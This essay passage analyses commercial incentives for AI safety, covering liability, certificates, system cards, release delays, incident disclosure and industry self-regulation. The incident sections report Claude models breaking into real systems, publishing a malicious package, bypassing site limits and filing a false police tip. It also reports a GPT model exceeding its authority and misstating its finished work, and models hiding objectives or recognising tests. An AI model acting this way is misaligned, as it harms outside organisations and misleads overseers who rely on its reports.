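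Liability reflects the cost of harm least accurately when a disaster costs more than the developer owns, because the developer pays nothing for damage beyond that point. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that it raised another $107.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. The total is about $239 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since June or what it owes for computing power. The table uses that total and a 1 in 1,000 chance of each disaster.

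| Damage | Expected cost to society | Most that Anthropic could expect to pay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $239 million | 24% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $239 million | 2.4% |

A loss in court over pirated books might have bankrupted Anthropic in 2025, but a year later it could have paid the settlement more than a hundred times over. A developer with this much money has far more to lose from a $100 billion accident than a small one does. Growth has therefore increased the size of accident that liability can deter, though most developers are still much poorer.

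Anthropic's shareholders could also lose more than the company's cash. The company was worth nearly $1.8 trillion at one point on its first day of trading, and a disaster could wipe that out. Victims couldn't collect that much, however, because most of the value depends on future sales that a disaster would probably end. In the same way, most of Character.AI's $1 billion valuation had vanished by the time its creditors needed the money. Shareholders would lose everything whether the damage came to $2 trillion or $20 trillion, so even with this larger stake they have no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

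## What developers do to look safe and what they do to be safe

Courts and contracts make developers pay for only a few kinds of harm, so most of the commercial pressure to be safe has to come from buyers who prefer a safer supplier. Those buyers mostly can't watch a developer at work, so they rely on what it shows them, such as certificates, test reports, delayed releases and admissions of accidents. A careless company could copy some of these cheaply.

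### Signals that a careless company can't afford

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why buyers should believe some signals and ignore others. An employer can't see how able an applicant is. If able people find studying easier, a degree can identify them even if the course teaches nothing useful, because only they find it worth the effort. Economists call such a degree a costly signal.

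Suppose banks will pay $20 million a year more to a developer they believe is careful. A careful developer could invite outside testers in and let them publish what they find, which would cost it $5 million a year because they would find little to fix. A careless developer would have to spend $60 million repairing what the testers found. Only the careful one gains from the invitation, so banks can believe it. In general, a signal works when

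cost to a careful developer < what buyers pay for the signal < cost to a careless developer.

A brochure about responsible AI doesn't help banks tell the careful developer from the careless one, because it costs both the same. If banks offered $80 million for the invitation, the careless developer would make the repairs and send it too. Banks could then no longer tell the two apart, but the repairs would have been made. The students in Spence's model learn nothing from their degree, whereas a developer that copies an expensive safety signal may become safer by doing so.

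### What the certificates certify

Security and AI-management certificates are usually the first thing a bank asks for.

| Certificate | Who checks | What they check | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | Whether the company's security controls exist and work | How the AI model behaves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Whether the company has policies, named managers, risk assessments and internal audits for AI | Whether a particular model is safe |
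| AIUC-1 | An auditor and technical testers | Whether an AI agent resists attacks, leaks and unauthorised actions | The developer's other models, including unreleased ones |

In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own controls, and accountants check the description. If the company promises to cancel a departing employee's passwords within a day, they might pick 40 people who left and look up when their access ended. A company with modest controls that it always follows can get a clean report. A "Type 1" report covers a single date, while a "Type 2" report covers several months.

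Anthropic (2025) describes its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as independent validation of its risk frameworks. That is fair, because the auditor looks at the framework. The auditor would ask who assesses the risk of misuse and who signs the assessment, but wouldn't try to get Claude to explain how to make a pathogen.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which published it in 2025, requires outside testing at least every three months and includes rules against helping with cyberattacks or catastrophic misuse. The company also arranges insurance for agents, and an insurer that bears part of the losses has a reason to be strict. But each certificate covers one agent, often one that another company has built on a developer's model.

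Any serious AI company can afford security audits such as SOC 2. A developer without a SOC 2 report may lose a bank's business, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have one, so the report can't help the bank choose among them.

### System cards and outside grades

A system card contains more about the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers tests required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, tests of forbidden uses and tests of Claude as an agent that operates a computer or writes code. It also includes, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the models might pursue aims Anthropic didn't intend. A bank can use the part about agents, but the rest mostly concerns harm to outsiders.

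The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the card. Even an honest card can mislead, because the tests can miss failures. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks, then saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. A careless developer might have kept the model running, but its published results from the original tests would have been just as reassuring.

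Models that recognise when they are being tested make this worse. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), Anthropic told investors that such awareness is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Nolan reports that Anthropic also expects its ability to measure how well its models follow its intentions may decline as the models get better at concealing their objectives.

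Outside testers can catch some of what a developer misses. Anthropic lists the British and American government testing institutes and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, as outside testers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. Each switched off some filters so that the other could test the models without them, and Anthropic ran the same evaluations on four OpenAI models and two of its own. A competitor has the skill and motive to find faults, which a consultant paid by the developer may lack. But the developer must permit these tests, and it can withdraw permission when a model is late or the results look bad.

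The best-known outside rating is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven developers on 33 indicators, such as whether they publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta got Ds and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek got Fs. No developer scored above a D for planning how to control systems as capable as people. The panel relied on public information and voluntary questionnaires, and did not inspect the companies.

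There is little sign that business buyers use the index. The companies that told Kahn why they chose Claude cited code, spreadsheets and security, and the banks that helped redesign Anthropic's logs were concerned with encryption keys and access. Sales figures can't show whether the grades influence buyers, because the three developers with the best grades also have the models that banks want most. Those three grades are so close that a bank would learn little by comparing them. A more likely audience is researchers deciding where to work, along with journalists and legislators.

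### Where the safety research goes

A developer's research is better evidence of its priorities than its grades are. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022 on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents. It considered three business reasons for such research: improving a company's reputation, complying with regulation and making products more useful.

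The largest group, 39% of the papers, covered better ways to train models on human feedback. Such training makes a model less likely to insult users and more likely to do what they want, so customers benefit directly. Another 13% covered robustness, which includes resisting unexpected or hostile inputs. The researchers found one paper on building small deceptive models to study deception, and none on how interactions between AI systems might endanger people. They didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to do either kind of work.

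This is roughly what one would expect if customers pay for safety they can notice. The exception is interpretability, which accounts for 24% of the papers and which Dario Amodei said had no commercial value for years. Companies evidently do some research out of conviction, or in the hope that it will make money later. The study counts papers rather than spending, and leaves out work that companies kept private.

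More recent figures are scarce. In one sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research on safety work, according to company figures that Wang and Soni report. This figure covers only one week and relies on one company's definition of safety work. To compare developers, a buyer would need the same figure from all of them every quarter, which is one of the disclosures Tomei and colleagues propose.

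### Holding a model back

Delaying a model is one of the most expensive ways for a developer to signal safety. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a new model would add 10% to the roughly $17 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, each week of delay would cost about $130 million in revenue.

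Some delays cost much less than that. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download. Sam Altman wanted more time to review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Once people have copies of such a model, the developer can't take it back. OpenAI planned to give the model away, so the delay cost it little revenue, and customers had no obvious part in the decision.

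In August 2026, weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next flagship, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The pause was short, and by late September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which was doing so well that Anthropic needed to respond.

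The September delay is more informative. On the 28th, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model could have come out as soon as October. The model had kept working beyond what users asked, sometimes without permission, and had been more deceptive than GPT-6 about what it had finished (TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

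At least four groups could have influenced the decision:

- **Customers.** A bank would hate an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did. No customer is known to have asked for the delay, but OpenAI could easily foresee the complaints.
- **Government.** OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.
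- **Staff.** OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the security concerns, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.
- **Conviction.** The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and its chief executive had joined the calls for a slowdown.

The evidence is most direct for the staff's role in the delay, since they found the problem and raised it. Fear of disappointing customers probably made it easier for managers to agree to the delay. The meeting with Trump may explain why OpenAI was willing to discuss it in public, but a model that misreports its work would have been awkward to sell even without the meeting.

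Customers also push the other way, because they complain about "laziness" too, which is when a model gives up on meeting an obstacle. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 during the delay, so it went without only the improvement. When thezvi reviewed Anthropic's prospectus some weeks later, he was already waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra.

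Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and ten days later the company released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said the slowdown should apply to models that can fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon, and not to current models, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The distinction is reasonable, but it let Anthropic support a slowdown without delaying anything it had ready to sell. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the September warnings might be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approached their stock-market listings. thezvi thinks Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

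Refusing a contract can cost a developer as much as delaying a model. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, it put a $200 million contract at risk, which a company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to do. The refusal was good evidence that Anthropic will lose money to keep a limit on how people use Claude, but it gave hospitals no information about how often Claude misreads a drug dose.

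### Reporting accidents that nobody had noticed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

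All three incidents began with an exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the target was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded in about an hour. The third model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real.

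Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, notified the organisations four days later and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic was also discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to every transcript. A second review, published in September, covered 481 million transcripts and brought the total to four incidents, all in environments from the same partner (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The company built software that blocks a model in real time when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

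Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described smaller incidents of four kinds: running commands through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on a tool. Some involved government websites. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a file that a local government's map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. Anthropic called the impact minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

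Anthropic was slow to find the worst-looking case. On 18 July, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited it from filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

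Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip, but it did not know about the tip for the first 72. Most of the delay is therefore evidence of weak monitoring more than of concealment. The July review had covered cybersecurity tests, whereas this incident occurred in an ordinary exercise in using web pages. The remaining nine days are harder to excuse, since in July Anthropic had notified victims three days after identifying the incidents.

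Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests less realistic and deprives models that will work on the internet of practice there. Customers probably didn't demand the cutoff, since the harm fell on a police department and other outsiders. Government pressure is a better explanation. On the day the report came out, the White House announced that AI companies now had to notify affected parties and fix such problems, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. But Anthropic had begun searching its own records months earlier, when no such requirement applied.

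### When silence pays

A developer that finds an accident nobody else has noticed can publish it or keep quiet. Keeping quiet pays when

loss from disclosing > chance of exposure × loss if exposed.

Suppose disclosing an accident would cost a developer $50 million in delayed sales, and being exposed for hiding it would cost $500 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected cost of hiding the accident is $25 million, so a developer that discloses it loses $25 million more on average than one that stays silent.

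The possibility of staff leaks makes silence less attractive. If 40 people know about the accident and each independently has a 1% chance of talking within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. The expected cost of silence is then about $165 million. In July, people at both Anthropic and Irregular knew what had happened, and OpenAI's disclosure had already prompted journalists to start looking.

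Buyers can also treat silence as bad news, an idea that the economist Paul Milgrom developed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). If every seller knows the quality of its goods and could prove it, buyers will assume that a quiet seller has something to hide. This works badly for accidents, because a quiet developer may simply have had none. How much suspicion it deserves depends on how common buyers think accidents are. Suppose half of the developers that have had an accident disclose it:

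| Share of developers that buyers think have had an accident | Chance that a silent developer has had one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 60% | 43% |

Before July 2026, a developer that reported no break-ins looked normal, but after OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported some, it looked lucky, secretive or unobservant. The first company to disclose therefore takes the largest risk and makes disclosure safer for the next. Anthropic disclosed nine days after OpenAI. It praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed the differences between the two cases, including that OpenAI's models had exploited a new vulnerability while Claude had used a connection left open by mistake. The list may be accurate, but it also presented Anthropic's accident to readers as the milder of the two.

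A developer can avoid having incidents to disclose by not looking for them. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to find its incidents, and a company that searched none would have a cleaner public record. Fear of lost sales could discourage monitoring even at a company whose managers would never lie, and this may be a more serious effect than lying.

The companies that disclosed in 2026 don't seem to have lost many customers over it. Banks tightened limits on every developer's agents, so they didn't single out Anthropic for disclosing. The visible consequences came from elsewhere. The Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". The Philadelphia police publicly rebuked Anthropic, and Anthropic and its competitors became subject to a new government requirement.

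The two companies that disclosed accidents are dominant and have more demand than they can easily meet, and most of their accidents did little damage. A small developer that told a hospital its agent had leaked patients' records might lose the account. It is also impossible to compare companies that disclosed accidents with companies that kept theirs secret.

### Promises that changed

Safety commitments are easy to make and, if a developer can revise them alone, fairly easy to drop. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it defined levels of danger and promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because testers thought the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the full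 definition of level 4 was missing.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy set out which abilities would trigger level 4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered tests for early warning signs. Anthropic had described the change in a marked-up document on its website, but few customers would have read it.

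Later revisions went further and removed Anthropic's obligation to pause, though the company kept the ability to do so, according to itbb in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Traders on a prediction market once gave about a one-in-three chance that the company would ever pause under the policy. Their estimate fell at each revision and is now about 2%.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly disclose the adjustment. This provision makes the race to the bottom that critics describe part of OpenAI's policy, though with conditions meant to slow it.

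Competition is the most likely cause of these changes, and Dario Amodei has been candid about it. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and said that Anthropic added to that pressure by doing safety work that he thought went beyond what other companies did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, also quotes him as saying that the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. If customers fully paid for the extra safety work, it would relieve the pressure. Amodei may have meant only that the costs come before the rewards, but his remark is hard to reconcile with his talk of "synergies".

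No large customer is known to have left because a developer weakened one of these policies. A bank has little standing to object because its contract covers its own data and services, not the developer's release decisions. Customers could change that by writing one of the developer's promises into the contract. For example, a contract could let the customer leave without penalty if the developer releases a model before finishing the tests in its published policy, so the developer would risk losing business by breaking its promise.

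### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies word a prospectus more carefully than an advertisement because shareholders can sue over it. In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. Anthropic also told investors that returns on its safety investments were unclear, Wang and Soni report. It nevertheless wrote that building trustworthy systems is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it".

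That sentence expresses a belief, while the one about unclear returns is closer to a finding. Anthropic had strong reason to show investors that safety brings in money, but it didn't, either because the effect is small or because nobody can separate it from the effect of better models.

Anthropic warned that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't accept "similar constraints" for safety, according to Yeni Şafak. It said that releasing new models often is part of staying at the frontier and increases customers' use, and therefore revenue. So every safety test that delays a release also delays the company's main source of growth. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will get them right.

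Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and its business. Analysts mostly agree. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes said that misbehaving models could slow deployments or damage companies' trust, and that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. A safety failure may hurt a company known for caution more than one that never claimed to be cautious.

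thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus also plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety, perhaps because investors don't like to hear it.

### One reputation for the whole industry

Anthropic warns investors that other developers' accidents could damage the whole industry's reputation. Such an accident could also bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" even if Anthropic's own models had not caused it, the Associated Press reports.

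A shared reputation weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Suppose the industry consists of three equal developers, A, B and C, and a serious accident at A would destroy $9 billion of their combined future profit. A can pay for a precaution that removes a 1% yearly chance of the accident.

| Whom customers blame | A's loss | B's and C's loss | Most A would pay each year |
|---|---|---|---|
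| Only A | $9 billion | Nothing | $90 million |
| Mostly A | $6 billion | $3 billion | $60 million |
| All three equally | $3 billion | $6 billion | $30 million |

In the last row, the precaution is worth $90 million a year to the three companies together, but A won't pay more than $30 million for it. A careful developer also gains less from being careful, because it still loses $3 billion when a careless rival has the accident. The banks' response to the July incidents was close to the one in the last row.

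B and C now have a reason to care how A behaves, and together would pay up to $60 million a year to make A safer. They can lobby for rules that bind all developers, share information about dangers, or inspect one another. Anthropic is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, where the largest developers work on common safety standards.

Other industries have organised themselves after a disaster damaged everyone's reputation, with mixed results. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit and grade every plant, and a bad grade can raise the operator's insurance premium. The operators believed that another accident anywhere could shut them all down, which is why Joseph Rees titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

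The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members of the programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a careless company could join for the reputation and change little.

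So far, AI developers' joint promises look more like the chemical industry's. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies met Trump and signed an agreement to police themselves, which he called a "constitution" and described as "morally binding". A company that breaks it faces no fine, no higher premium and no inspection.
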